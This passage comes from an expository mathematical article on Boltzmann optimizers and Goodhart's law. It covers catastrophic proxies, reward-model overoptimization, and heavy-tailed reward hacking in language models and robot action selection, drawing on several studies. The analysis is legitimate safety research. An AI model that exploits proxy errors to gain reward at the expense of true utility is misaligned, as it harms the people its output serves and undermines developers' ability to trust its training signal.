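The base density affects where on the curve or surface the agent ends up. In the limit, the density at each point x, per unit of length or area, is proportional to p(x)/√(det H(x)), where H now includes only the curvature in the directions leading away from the set. De Bortoli and Desolneux use the example of the ellipse x² + 4y² = 1, with utility equal to minus the squared error in this equation. With a uniform base, the density is twice as high at the ends of the long axis as at the ends of the short axis, because the error grows more slowly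 with distance from the ellipse there. A simulation at β = 1,000 confirmed the predicted distribution.

This result makes it harder to read the Boltzmann formula as an observer's least committed guess. An observer who knows that the average shortfall is close to zero arrives at the uneven distribution on the ellipse, but one who knows only that the agent always chooses a point on the ellipse would more naturally guess a uniform distribution. De Bortoli and Desolneux make the two distributions agree by choosing a base density that cancels the effect of the curvature.

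A set of best options can also cross itself. If the utility is −x²y² on the square where x and y both run from −1 to 1, every point on either axis is optimal. De Bortoli and Desolneux's assumptions exclude this case because the curvature across each axis disappears at the crossing. The near-optimal region is widest there, so the probability all concentrates at the crossing as β grows, although that point is no better than any other on the axes. The convergence is extremely slow, and at β = 10¹² about 31% of the agent's choices still lie more than 0.1 away from the crossing in x or y.

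A space of infinitely many dimensions, such as the set of all possible temperature curves over a day, has no uniform distribution in the usual sense, so the modeller has to supply another base distribution. Hwang (1981), in *A generalization of Laplace's method*, treats a Gaussian base distribution and a quadratic utility. Under a condition on where the optimum lies, the limit is the base distribution conditioned on the set of best options, which is again Gaussian.

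### How quickly the distribution approaches its limit

When several peaks are tied, the agent's choices must gather around each peak, and each peak's share of the probability must approach its final value. Hasenpflug and colleagues bound the combined error for smooth peaks and for curves and surfaces of best options. The ordinary Wasserstein distance to the limit is at most a constant times β^(−1/2). No better general rate is possible, because the average distance of a normal distribution with variance 1/β from its centre shrinks at exactly this rate.

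In one of the paper's examples, the base is uniform and utility is −(x − 2)² around x = 2 and −x² exp(x) around x = 0. Both peaks have curvature 2, so each gets half of the probability in the limit. But the peak at 0 is lopsided, and expanding its integral one step further gives it a share of about 0.5 + 0.14/β when β is large but finite. This small excess hardly affects the average distance, but it matters for versions of the Wasserstein distance that penalize long moves more heavily. Averaging the cube of the distance and taking the cube root gives an error that shrinks only like β^(−1/3), which matches the paper's numerical result. The paper proves that the faster rate of β^(−1/2) holds for all such versions if no peak ever has more than its final share and all the sets of best options have the same dimension.

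### Options that the agent never finds

Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, with a uniform base distribution, and utility is 1 at x = 0.3 and 0 everywhere else. The supremum of utility is 1, but the essential supremum is 0 because x = 0.3 has base probability zero. A single point doesn't affect any integral over the base distribution, so the Boltzmann optimizer's distribution stays uniform at every β, and it chooses x = 0.3 with probability zero.

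Cross and colleagues' general definition of an optimizer requires probability to concentrate near the supremum for every measurable utility function, including the one in this example. Their condition that p leave out no part of the space doesn't rule out this example, since every interval has positive probability and only the single point has none. On a continuum, the Boltzmann optimizer therefore meets their definition only for bounded utilities whose supremum and essential supremum agree. Replacing the supremum with the essential supremum would admit the Boltzmann optimizer but exclude their cruder one, which directly picks the best option and so gets an expected utility of 1 here instead of 0.

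The problem doesn't arise for continuous utilities. If a continuous g exceeds a number M at one point, it also exceeds M in a small region around that point, and that region has positive base probability. Cross and colleagues assume continuous utilities in their results about continuous worlds, so the problem doesn't affect those results.

The problem also disappears on a computer, where numbers have finitely many digits. If the options are 2⁵³ equally likely values and exactly one is good, the agent chooses it half the time when β is about 37. As with the two peaks on a grid, the continuous model and its finest practical approximation have opposite limits as β grows.

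Another kind of failure occurs when no option attains the highest utility. Let the options be all the non-negative numbers, with base density exp(−x) and utility −1/(1 + x). Utility approaches 0 as x increases but never reaches it. The agent's choices gather around x = √β − 1, which grows without bound as β increases. At β = 10,000, the agent typically chooses a number near 99 and falls about 0.01 short of the supremum. Its utility approaches the supremum as β grows, as the definition of an optimizer requires, but its choices have no limiting distribution. *Under what conditions do Gibbs measures concentrate on the minimizers* gives Hwang's result that, for continuous utilities, a limiting distribution can exist only if some option attains the maximum.

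### When the location never settles

Even if the maximum exists and the range of options is closed and bounded, the agent's distribution may not converge as β grows. It always converges along some sequence of growing values of β, but different sequences can lead to different limits.

For example, let utility have two equally high peaks, A and B, whose near-optimal masses for small ε are proportional to

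√ε (2 + sin(ln ln(1/ε))) for peak A, and 2√ε for peak B.

Both peaks have λ = 1/2, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't grow or shrink as a power of β. For large β, the odds of A against B are close to (2 + sin(ln ln β)) / 2, which keeps moving between 3/2 and 1/2, so the agent's choices never converge. Peak A has about 60% of the probability near β = 120, 33% near β = 10⁴⁸ and 60% again near β = 10¹¹¹⁹. The agent's performance still converges, because its expected shortfall falls steadily and is about 1/(2β).

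The utility function in this example can be continuous, with a single highest point on each peak. But it has no fixed curvature at the top of A, because that peak alternates between slightly broader and slightly narrower shapes as one zooms in. By Hwang's formula, this behaviour cannot occur when every peak has a definite, positive curvature.

Physicists have found more dramatic cases in models with infinitely many interacting parts. Chazottes and Hochman consider infinite sequences of zeros and ones in *On the zero-temperature limit of Gibbs states* (2009). The distribution over sequences maximizes β times the average utility per symbol plus the entropy per symbol. Utility is highest on a set X of sequences and falls with distance from X. They build X from two families of blocks, one with more than two thirds zeros in each block and the other with less than one third.

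The construction uses longer blocks at each stage. At odd stages, the family with few zeros has more members than the other family's size raised to the hundredth power, and at even stages the reverse holds. As β grows, the distribution comes to depend on the structure of longer blocks, and nearly all the probability goes to whichever family is larger at that length. The typical proportion of zeros therefore keeps switching between more than two thirds and less than one third. As with peaks A and B, the relative number of near-optimal options never settles, but here almost all the probability moves from one family to the other each time.

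*Zero-temperature phase diagram for double-well type potentials in the summable variation class* (2015) studies a simpler family of models with only two optimal sequences, one all zeros and the other all ones. In some of these models, the probabilities of the two converge to fixed shares as the temperature approaches zero. In others, the distribution converges to all zeros along one series of temperatures approaching zero and to all ones along another.

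Chazottes and Hochman note that for sequences on a line, the limit as β grows always exists if each symbol's contribution to utility depends only on symbols within a fixed distance. But for grids of three or more dimensions, they construct utilities with this property for which no choice of equilibrium distributions converges.

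## What does strong optimization of a slightly wrong utility do?

People often can't write down exactly what they want, so they give an agent a proxy, a target utility g that resembles but differs from the true utility f. For example, a school that cares about education may reward test scores. As β rises, the true utility that a Boltzmann optimizer produces with a proxy can increase over a wide range of β and then fall sharply, even if g is wrong about only a tiny share of the options. The results below assume that both utilities are bounded, since heavy-tailed errors raise separate problems.

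### When true utility rises and when it falls

As β rises, expected target utility grows at a rate equal to its variance. The same calculation for true utility gives

dE_β[f] / dβ = Σ π_β(x) f(x) (g(x) − E_β[g]) = Cov_β(f, g),

the covariance of true and target utility under the agent's current choice probabilities. True utility rises as long as the options that g ranks higher also tend to be better according to f, among the options that the agent now chooses. It falls once the relationship reverses. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give the same condition for a method that draws several answers from a language model and picks one by softmax. The true reward peaks where its covariance with the proxy is zero.

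The identity also shows which errors are harmful. If e = g − f is the error, then

Cov_β(f, g) = Var_β(f) + Cov_β(f, e).

Suppose the error is independent of true utility under the base distribution. Since exp(βg) is the product of exp(βf) and exp(βe), optimization reweights the two separately, and they stay independent at every β. The last term is then zero, so true utility never falls as β grows. At any β, the agent achieves the same true utility as if it had optimized f itself, but it moves further from the base distribution because it also selects for the error. True utility can fall only if the error tends to be larger for worse options among those the agent is likely to choose.

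Cross and colleagues use a version of the railway junction with an error of this kind. The agent values three of the four states correctly but values the crash at 1.0 instead of 0.0. If all four states are equally likely at β = 0, the covariance there is already −0.01, so human value falls as soon as β increases. Suppose instead that the crash has a base probability of one in a million and the other three states share the rest equally.

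| β | Crash, uniform base | Mean human value, uniform base | Crash, rare at the start | Mean human value, rare at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.0001% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.0007% | 0.87 |
| 40 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.016% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.00004 | 6% | 0.84 |
| 150 | over 99.99% | below 0.00001 | 91% | 0.08 |

With the uniform base, mean target utility rises from 0.75 to 0.96 between β = 0 and β = 10, while mean human value falls by almost half. When the crash is rare at the start, human value first rises because the agent learns to avoid needless turns, then peaks near β = 40. The crash becomes as likely as the best state at β = 127, according to the crossover formula. An engineer who tested the agent at β = 20 would find a positive covariance and might conclude that more optimization would help, but it would help only up to about β = 40.

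The curve can also have more than one peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. But their proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with the strength of optimization. Suppose four groups of options have target utilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, true utilities of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and base probabilities of roughly 1, e⁻¹⁰, e⁻³⁰ and e⁻⁶⁰. Mean true utility is then close to 0 at β = 0, 0.99 at β = 45, 0.01 at β = 75 and 0.99 at β = 105. Simpler cases do guarantee a single turning point, such as when true utility rises and then falls as target utility increases.

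### When can a test rule out a catastrophic proxy?

Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who train an agent until its utility g passes some test of similarity to human utility f, and then let it optimize the world with increasing power. They call g η-catastrophic for f if the expected value of f ends up no higher than η as β grows without limit. This must hold for every base distribution that covers the whole space and every optimizer that meets their four conditions. If η is the lowest level of human utility, they call g catastrophic.

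The definition is strict because, for each option that maximizes g, the class includes an optimizer that jumps straight to it. So if g is η-catastrophic, every such option has a human utility of at most η.

Cross and colleagues consider a finite world of N states, where both utilities take values from 0 to 1 on a common scale and 1 is the best imaginable outcome. A proxy g passes the test if it differs from f in at most a share r of the states. If f is not constant and is below 1 everywhere, some catastrophic proxy passes exactly when r is at least 1/N. One such proxy raises the value of the worst state to 1, as in the junction, and matches f everywhere else. A smaller r would allow no errors at all, so any test that tolerates even one wrong state will pass a catastrophic proxy. A junction with 20 switches has about a million configurations, and a proxy that is wrong about only one of them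 can be catastrophic.

The more perfect states there are, the more values a proxy must change to be catastrophic. If K states have f = 1 and f takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when r is at least (K + 1)/N. Any perfect state that g still values at 1 is optimal under g, so a catastrophic proxy must devalue all K. It must also change the value of at least one other state, because otherwise the best remaining state under g would have a middling value under f. When f takes only two values, K changes are sometimes enough.

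A proxy can do a lot of damage without being catastrophic in this sense. Suppose one state is perfect and g wrongly gives the worst state a value of 1 as well. An optimizer that jumps to the perfect state does no harm, so g isn't η-catastrophic for any η below 1. But a Boltzmann optimizer with a uniform base ends up in the worst state half the time.

In the continuous version, a state is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and both utilities are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. The researchers sample states from a probability density f. The agent passes if the probability that its utility differs from the human one by more than a tolerance α is less than r. Cross and colleagues prove that for every f, α and r, however small r is, some catastrophic proxy passes this test.

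Their proof builds the proxy by adding a thin spike to the human utility:

1. Cut off the extremes of f, so that values below c become c and values above 1 − c become 1 − c, where c is the smaller of α/2 and 1/4. This changes no value by more than the tolerance, and it leaves room above the best states.
2. Choose a state b where f is 0. Inside a small ball of radius δ around b, replace the utility with a cone that rises to 1 at b.
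3. Add a second cone around another state that falls to 0, so that the proxy still takes every value from 0 to 1.
4. Shrink δ until the chance of sampling a state inside either ball is below r.

The proxy has a single best state, b, so every optimizer in the class concentrates its probability around b in the limit. But b is one of the worst states for humans. The proof relies on sampling from a density, which gives a small enough ball almost no probability. If the researchers always checked the one worst state, no proxy could be fully catastrophic, but η-catastrophic proxies would still exist for every η above 0.

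### How much optimization does the spike need?

The theorem describes only the limit, not the value of β at which the spike takes over, but we can estimate that value for a Boltzmann optimizer. Let the options be the numbers from 0 to 1 with f(x) = x, and let the base distribution and the test both be uniform. The spike is at x = 0, the worst option, and the second cone is at x = 1/2. Together they cover a length of 3δ, so δ = r/3 is small enough to pass the test.

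After the cut-off, all options above 1 − c have a target utility of 1 − c. Together with the slope just below them, their total weight is about exp(β(1 − c)) (c + 1/β). The spike's weight is about exp(β) δ / (β(1 − c)), so the odds of the spike against the good options are approximately

δ exp(βc) / [(1 − c)(1 + βc)].

The spike takes over when these odds reach 1.

| Tolerance α | Allowed share of larger errors r | β at which the spike takes over |
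|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 157 |
| 0.1 | one in a million | 356 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1,580 |
| 0.01 | one in a million | 3,570 |
| 0.01 | one in a trillion | 6,450 |

With a tighter test, mean human value still falls eventually, but at a higher β. Making the tolerance α ten times smaller raises that β about tenfold, because the spike rises only α/2 above the good options. Making the spike rarer by reducing r has much less effect, because the required β grows only with the logarithm of the spike's rarity. With a tolerance of 0.1 and r of 1%, mean human value climbs from 0.5 to about 0.95 near β = 45, then falls to 0.49 at β = 157 and about 0.001 at β = 300.

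More dimensions delay the turn further, because most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, where the cone is low. But they also make the spike harder to find. In a cube with 100 dimensions, a ball around the centre with a radius of almost 1/2 reaches nearly to the sides but fills only about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ of the volume, so researchers who sampled states uniformly would never land in it. If the tolerance is 0.1 and the flat top of good options has 1% of the base probability, the spike takes over by about β = 15,000.

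### Leaving something out, or weighting it wrongly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy error more familiar than a spike, in which the designer leaves out something that matters. In its model, a state of the world has several attributes, and more of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy includes only some of the attributes.

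They prove that if the agent settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every omitted attribute falls to its lowest possible level. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. Their example is a content recommendation system. True utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. In their simulation, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, whichever two attributes the proxy includes. If no attribute can go below 0, the agent ends with a true utility of 14.1, while the highest possible is 20, with each attribute at 5.

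Another theorem shows that true utility falls below any chosen level if two conditions hold. For every number u, the feasible states with a true utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set, and the lowest possible level of some omitted attribute must be low enough.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. In Neth's example, the utility of a state is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, neither can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends with x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. That is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a gain if it started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4. The condition is too weak because it holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimizing the proxy makes things worse than they were. It is too strong because it excludes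 every utility that is bounded below. If we pass x + y through an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, the ranking of states and the harm from maximizing happiness stay the same, but the condition no longer holds.

Neth's replacements also work for bounded utilities. If every truly best state has some omitted attribute above its minimum, maximizing the proxy can't produce a best state. To show a loss relative to the starting point, Neth makes the stronger assumption that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and that every state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. A university department that maximizes its publication count would fit this if no number of papers could make up for a complete lack of significance. These are still long-run results, and Neth points out that they don't show how quickly the harm arrives.

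Neth also notes that a proxy can count every attribute and still weight them wrongly. The remaining theorem from Cross and colleagues covers such proxies. Human utility is a continuous, increasing function of a list of attributes, and the test guarantees that the agent's utility is some other continuous, increasing function of the same list. If the feasible combinations are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy exists exactly when human utility is η or less somewhere on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can be improved without making another worse. An agent that maximizes any increasing utility ends up on this frontier, but the test doesn't determine where.

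Suppose that two attributes a and b can take any non-negative values with a² + b² ≤ 1, and human utility is 2a + b, with a maximum of 2.24. An agent that reverses the weights and maximizes a + 2b produces a human utility of 1.79, or 80% of the maximum. The worst point on the frontier is a = 0 and b = 1, where human utility is 1, or 45% of the maximum. By the theorem, some increasing utility leads the agent to that point, but no utility that passes the test is guaranteed to push human utility lower. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but still sacrifices satisfaction completely.

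This test gives more protection than the one in the continuous version. A proxy can be fully catastrophic only if the feasible combination that is worst for humans lies on the frontier. This requires that no other feasible combination be higher than it in every attribute, and that none be lower than it in every attribute. Cross and colleagues call such cases possible but not very natural.

### Would training find such a proxy?

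These theorems prove that bad proxies exist but not how likely training is to produce one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. They concede that the spiked proxy is unnatural, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with humans. Calculating the probability of catastrophe would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces. They suggest one that favours simple functions, since there is evidence that machine learning does so. But a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it, and changing the language can give a particular function almost any probability. Their remaining worry is that optimization could escalate out of control without warning, and they suggest designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers.

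Simplicity alone doesn't make a proxy safe, because some harmful errors are easy to describe. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the real goal gives a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy is correct except that it gives M/20, instead of nothing, for a state that is useful only as a step towards that goal. Staying in that state yields M/20 at every step, which is more than the long-run average from pursuing the real goal, so the agent never moves on. This error needs no spike at an arbitrary point, and it resembles common human mistakes such as valuing money for its own sake.

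*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) addresses likelihood more directly. It studies an agent that selects from a large space of outcomes and shows that the result is catastrophic with high probability, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). That conclusion depends on how the catastrophe paper's model generates errors. The covariance identity shows that errors independent of true utility would not have this effect on a Boltzmann optimizer.

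Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that harm is plausibly the default under strong optimization. Training always leaves some gap between what developers intend and what a model learns, and without a mathematical description of this gap, nobody can tell whether it is a kind that leads to collapse. They conclude that developers can't locate the turning point in advance and should limit how far they optimize general-purpose AI. In the Boltzmann model, someone who knew f, g and p could calculate the turning point, so the difficulty is that developers don't know f. If they can evaluate a sample of the agent's choices, they can still estimate the covariance at the current β and stop when it reaches zero. Neth discusses a strategy like this but warns that people may not be able to tell whether things are getting worse, especially if the damage is delayed.

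### Experiments with reward models

Researchers have measured the effect of optimizing a proxy most carefully in language models. A reward model is a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train a language model or to choose among its answers. Because human judgements are expensive to collect in large numbers, most of these experiments replace them with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labels the data used to train a smaller proxy model, and its scores are treated as the true utility.

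Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced this design. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They optimized the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to produce higher-scoring answers. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they found that the gain in gold score followed

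best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d),

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the methods. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that value, which means four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

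Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so the two methods are hard to compare by KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues show that if gold scores and the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, the expected gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. It fell instead, so the errors must have been of some other kind. Gao and colleagues also tested a penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning. Whatever the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping early. A Boltzmann optimizer behaves the same way, since a larger penalty per nat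 means a lower β on the same path. They caution that their finding about the penalty may be sensitive to their training settings.

Their language models are now several generations old, but later experiments have found the same pattern. Khalaf and colleagues first made an artificial proxy for 60,000 answers to one prompt. It matched the true reward except among the answers it scored highest, where it reversed the order. True reward rose and then fell as n increased. When the reversal affected only the top 5% of answers and n was about 50 or more, a softmax choice with a well-chosen β achieved about 10% more true reward than always taking the top-scoring answer.

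They then trained small proxies on up to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Several of these proxies produced a rise and fall, and a tuned β again reached the peak without the decline. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, the best choice was not to optimize at all. Khalaf and colleagues describe the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) repeats this. But the outcome depends on the proxy as well as the method, since their own classification also includes proxies that improve true reward throughout, ones that harm it immediately and ones that harm it before improving it.

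The survey finds over-optimization in reinforcement learning, in direct preference optimization (which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model) and in methods that select among finished answers. It also occurs in robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used scores for safety and task success to choose among 75 candidate actions. Without this selection, the robot's model completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Softmax selection at well-chosen values of β raised this by 8 or 9 percentage points, but at β = 0.5 most of the gain disappeared because selection made too little use of the scores. At very high β, selection tended to favor actions with inflated scores. No single β was best for both safe completion and safety violations under every type of scoring error, so the benefit was modest.

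The height of the peak depends on how much people have told the proxy. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on the gain in true reward when rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For any agent, expected utility minus KL/β can't exceed (1/β) ln Z(β), which here is βσ²/2 above the average reward. Choosing the β that gives the tightest limit shows that an agent within K nats of its base distribution can gain at most σ√(2K). The data impose another limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M random answers is only about σ√(2 ln 2M) better than average. Combining the two, the gain is at most

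σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2sM)}),

where s is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt. If all answers are relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 38%.

Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tried both best-of-n and the Boltzmann formula, applied to 8,192 sampled answers for each of 128 prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score it reached at any strength of optimization. This peak grew roughly in proportion to the square root of ln M under both methods, even though the gold scores weren't exactly normal. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the allowed KL divergence grow with ln M, because a smaller limit wastes information and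 a larger one risks over-optimization.

A better target can remove the decline, at least over the range tested. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and lowered the score of any answer on which the prediction was poor. Performance then kept improving as n increased, whereas ordinary best-of-n sampling showed the usual rise and fall. The penalty discourages unusual answers, for which the proxy has the least evidence.

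So the rise and fall is common, though not universal, under strong optimization of a fixed, learned proxy. The experiments are weaker evidence about the catastrophes in the theorems, because they cover only a limited range of optimization. A disastrous answer that the base model gives once in a billion tries would appear among 60,000 candidates in only about one of every 17,000 searches, however highly the proxy scored it.

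## What happens when utility has no upper bound?

Most of the results so far assume that utility has an upper bound. Some things people want an agent to increase, such as a trader's profit, have no obvious upper bound. Without one, the Boltzmann formula defines a distribution only if very high utilities become rare quickly enough under the base distribution.

### When does the optimizer exist?

The formula divides by Z(β), the average of exp(βg) under p, so Z(β) must be finite. It can be infinite if exp(βg) grows faster at high utilities than the probabilities shrink. Low utilities can't cause this, because exp(βg) is below 1 whenever g is negative. Suppose the options are the real numbers and p is a standard normal distribution. Then Z(β) is finite for every β if g(x) = x, but infinite for every positive β if g(x) = x³, even though both functions rank the options in the same order.

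When utility is normally distributed under p with variance σ², the optimizer exists for every β. Its utility is also normally distributed with variance σ², but the mean is higher by βσ². The KL divergence is β²σ²/2, so doubling the gain in mean utility requires four times the KL divergence. The optimizer's utility never concentrates around one value, because its variance is the same at every β. But its mean grows without bound as β increases, so the probability of exceeding any fixed level tends to 1.

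Suppose utility has an exponential distribution with rate r, so that it exceeds t with probability exp(−rt). Then Z(β) = r/(r − β) for β < r, and Z(β) is infinite for β ≥ r. When β < r, the agent's utility has an exponential distribution with the lower rate r − β and a mean of 1/(r − β). With r = 1, the mean is 2 at β = 0.5, 10 at β = 0.9 and 100 at β = 0.99, and the KL divergence is 0.3, 6.7 and 94 nats. As β approaches r, each further nat adds slightly more than 1/r of utility. An agent that loses 1/r or less of utility per nat therefore always gains by raising β closer to r, and no distribution is best for it.

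The model can also stop being defined while expected utility is still low. If the base density of utility t is proportional to exp(−rt)/t³ for t above 1, Z is finite at β = r but infinite for any larger β. Expected utility at β = r is only 2, and no Boltzmann optimizer with this base distribution can exceed that.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential, as a power law does. If utility is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every positive β, so no Boltzmann optimizer exists. If utility also has a finite mean, a bound on KL divergence from p no longer bounds expected utility. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a distribution can then have arbitrarily high expected utility while its KL divergence from p is arbitrarily small.

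In their proof, they pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all options above it to c/t, keeping relative probabilities the same among those options and among the rest. Every option above the threshold is worth more than t, so expected utility rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) ln(1/P(g > t)). In a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence tends to zero as t increases.

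For example, let the chance of exceeding t be 1/t³ for t above 1, which gives a mean of 1.5. The table shows three ways to raise the mean by 100.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.67% | 0.14 |
| 10⁶ | 0.0067% | 0.002 |
| 10⁹ | 0.0000067% | 0.000003 |

If utility had a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, this gain would take about 6,700 nats. The agent in the last row behaves like the base distribution except about once in 15 million choices, when it hits a jackpot. The concentration condition of Cross and colleagues excludes this kind of gamble.

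Such large gains from so little KL divergence are impossible if Z(β) is finite for some positive β, because expected utility minus KL/β is then at most (1/β) ln Z(β), as shown earlier. Kwa and colleagues add that in the light-tailed case the largest possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does.

### Proxies with independent errors

Suppose again that the target utility is g = f + e, where the error e is independent of the true utility f under p. The partition function of g is then the product of the partition functions of f and e. If both are finite, the result for bounded utilities still holds, and at any given β the error doesn't reduce the true utility the agent achieves.

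The error still makes optimization less efficient. If f and e are normally distributed, the gain in true utility at a fixed KL divergence is ρ times what it would be without the error, where ρ is the correlation between f and g. If f and e have equal variances, the agent gets about 71% of the possible gain.

An error with an exponential tail of rate r does more damage, because the optimizer exists only for β below r. If f is standard normal and r = 1, true utility rises by less than 1 as β approaches 1, while the expected error grows without limit. A theorem of Kwa and colleagues states that if f and e are independent and light-tailed and f has no upper bound, then true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty falls to zero. The example meets those assumptions, so the theorem needs a stronger one, such as finite partition functions for f and e at every β. Normal errors satisfy this condition.

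If the error e is heavy-tailed, its partition function is infinite for every positive β, so no Boltzmann optimizer exists for the proxy, even if the true utility f would be easy to optimize alone. An agent can get an enormous proxy score with almost no KL divergence. If f is light-tailed, such a small KL divergence allows almost no gain in true utility. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This conclusion doesn't require f and e to be independent.

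The result also holds for language models, which build a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Kwa and colleagues reweight whole texts according to their reward, then choose next-token probabilities that reproduce the new distribution over texts. But the theorem shows only that such models exist. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome of training with a KL penalty depends on the learning process, and that reward and KL divergence will more likely both grow without limit. They worry more about training that holds the KL divergence fixed, where they expect true utility to end up close to the original model's.

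### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random sequences, which were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best of these 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They concluded that the rewards were probably light-tailed, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors were too.

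We can learn little about much rarer answers from samples of this size, and even the visible tail is hard to classify. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tried to compare the tails of toxicity scores for text from several language models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model seemed to change the estimated tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. In another test, the tails looked heavy because the scoring scale stopped at 1, and they no longer looked heavy after a change of scale.

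Because the reward models they measured looked light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues added heavy-tailed errors. One simulation used best-of-n sampling with n up to 65,536. True utility had a standard deviation of 2, and most of the errors had a standard deviation of 1. With normal errors, true utility kept rising. With Student-t or log-normal errors, it peaked and then fell in all six cases, usually after 100 to 1,000 draws. In another experiment, they trained Pythia 1B with a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" and a KL target of 0.5. The proxy reward passed a billion, and the model wrote text consisting largely of that word. They caution that the result depends on the training settings.

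In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the size of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which made the tail heavier without changing the ranking of answers. Under a KL penalty, scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an option's probability more heavily, mostly prevented the collapse. Zhang and colleagues note that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so these experiments show the effect of a heavy tail but don't measure how often one occurs.

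### Selecting the highest scores

Several mathematical accounts of Goodhart's law use a simpler model of optimization, in which the agent draws options from p and keeps only those whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. This model works even if Z is infinite. If the proxy's errors are independent of true utility, selection can't lower the average true utility, because a better option is at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one.

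*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if true utility is bounded, then under mild conditions, as the score threshold rises, the average true utility of the options above it approaches that of a Boltzmann optimizer that targets true utility directly. The optimizer's β equals the rate at which the error's tail decays. A normal tail eventually decays faster than any exponential, so true utility approaches its maximum. An exponential tail has a finite rate, so true utility levels off below the maximum. A heavy tail has a rate of zero, so true utility returns to its base average.

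Suppose f is uniform between 0 and 1, and the error is at least 0.1 and exceeds t with probability (0.1/t)³. The correlation between f and the proxy is then 0.96.

| Threshold for the proxy | Share of options that pass | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0.50 |
| 1.07 | 8% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.67 |
| 10 | about one in a million | 0.53 |

With an exponential error of the same standard deviation, the average would level off at 0.91.

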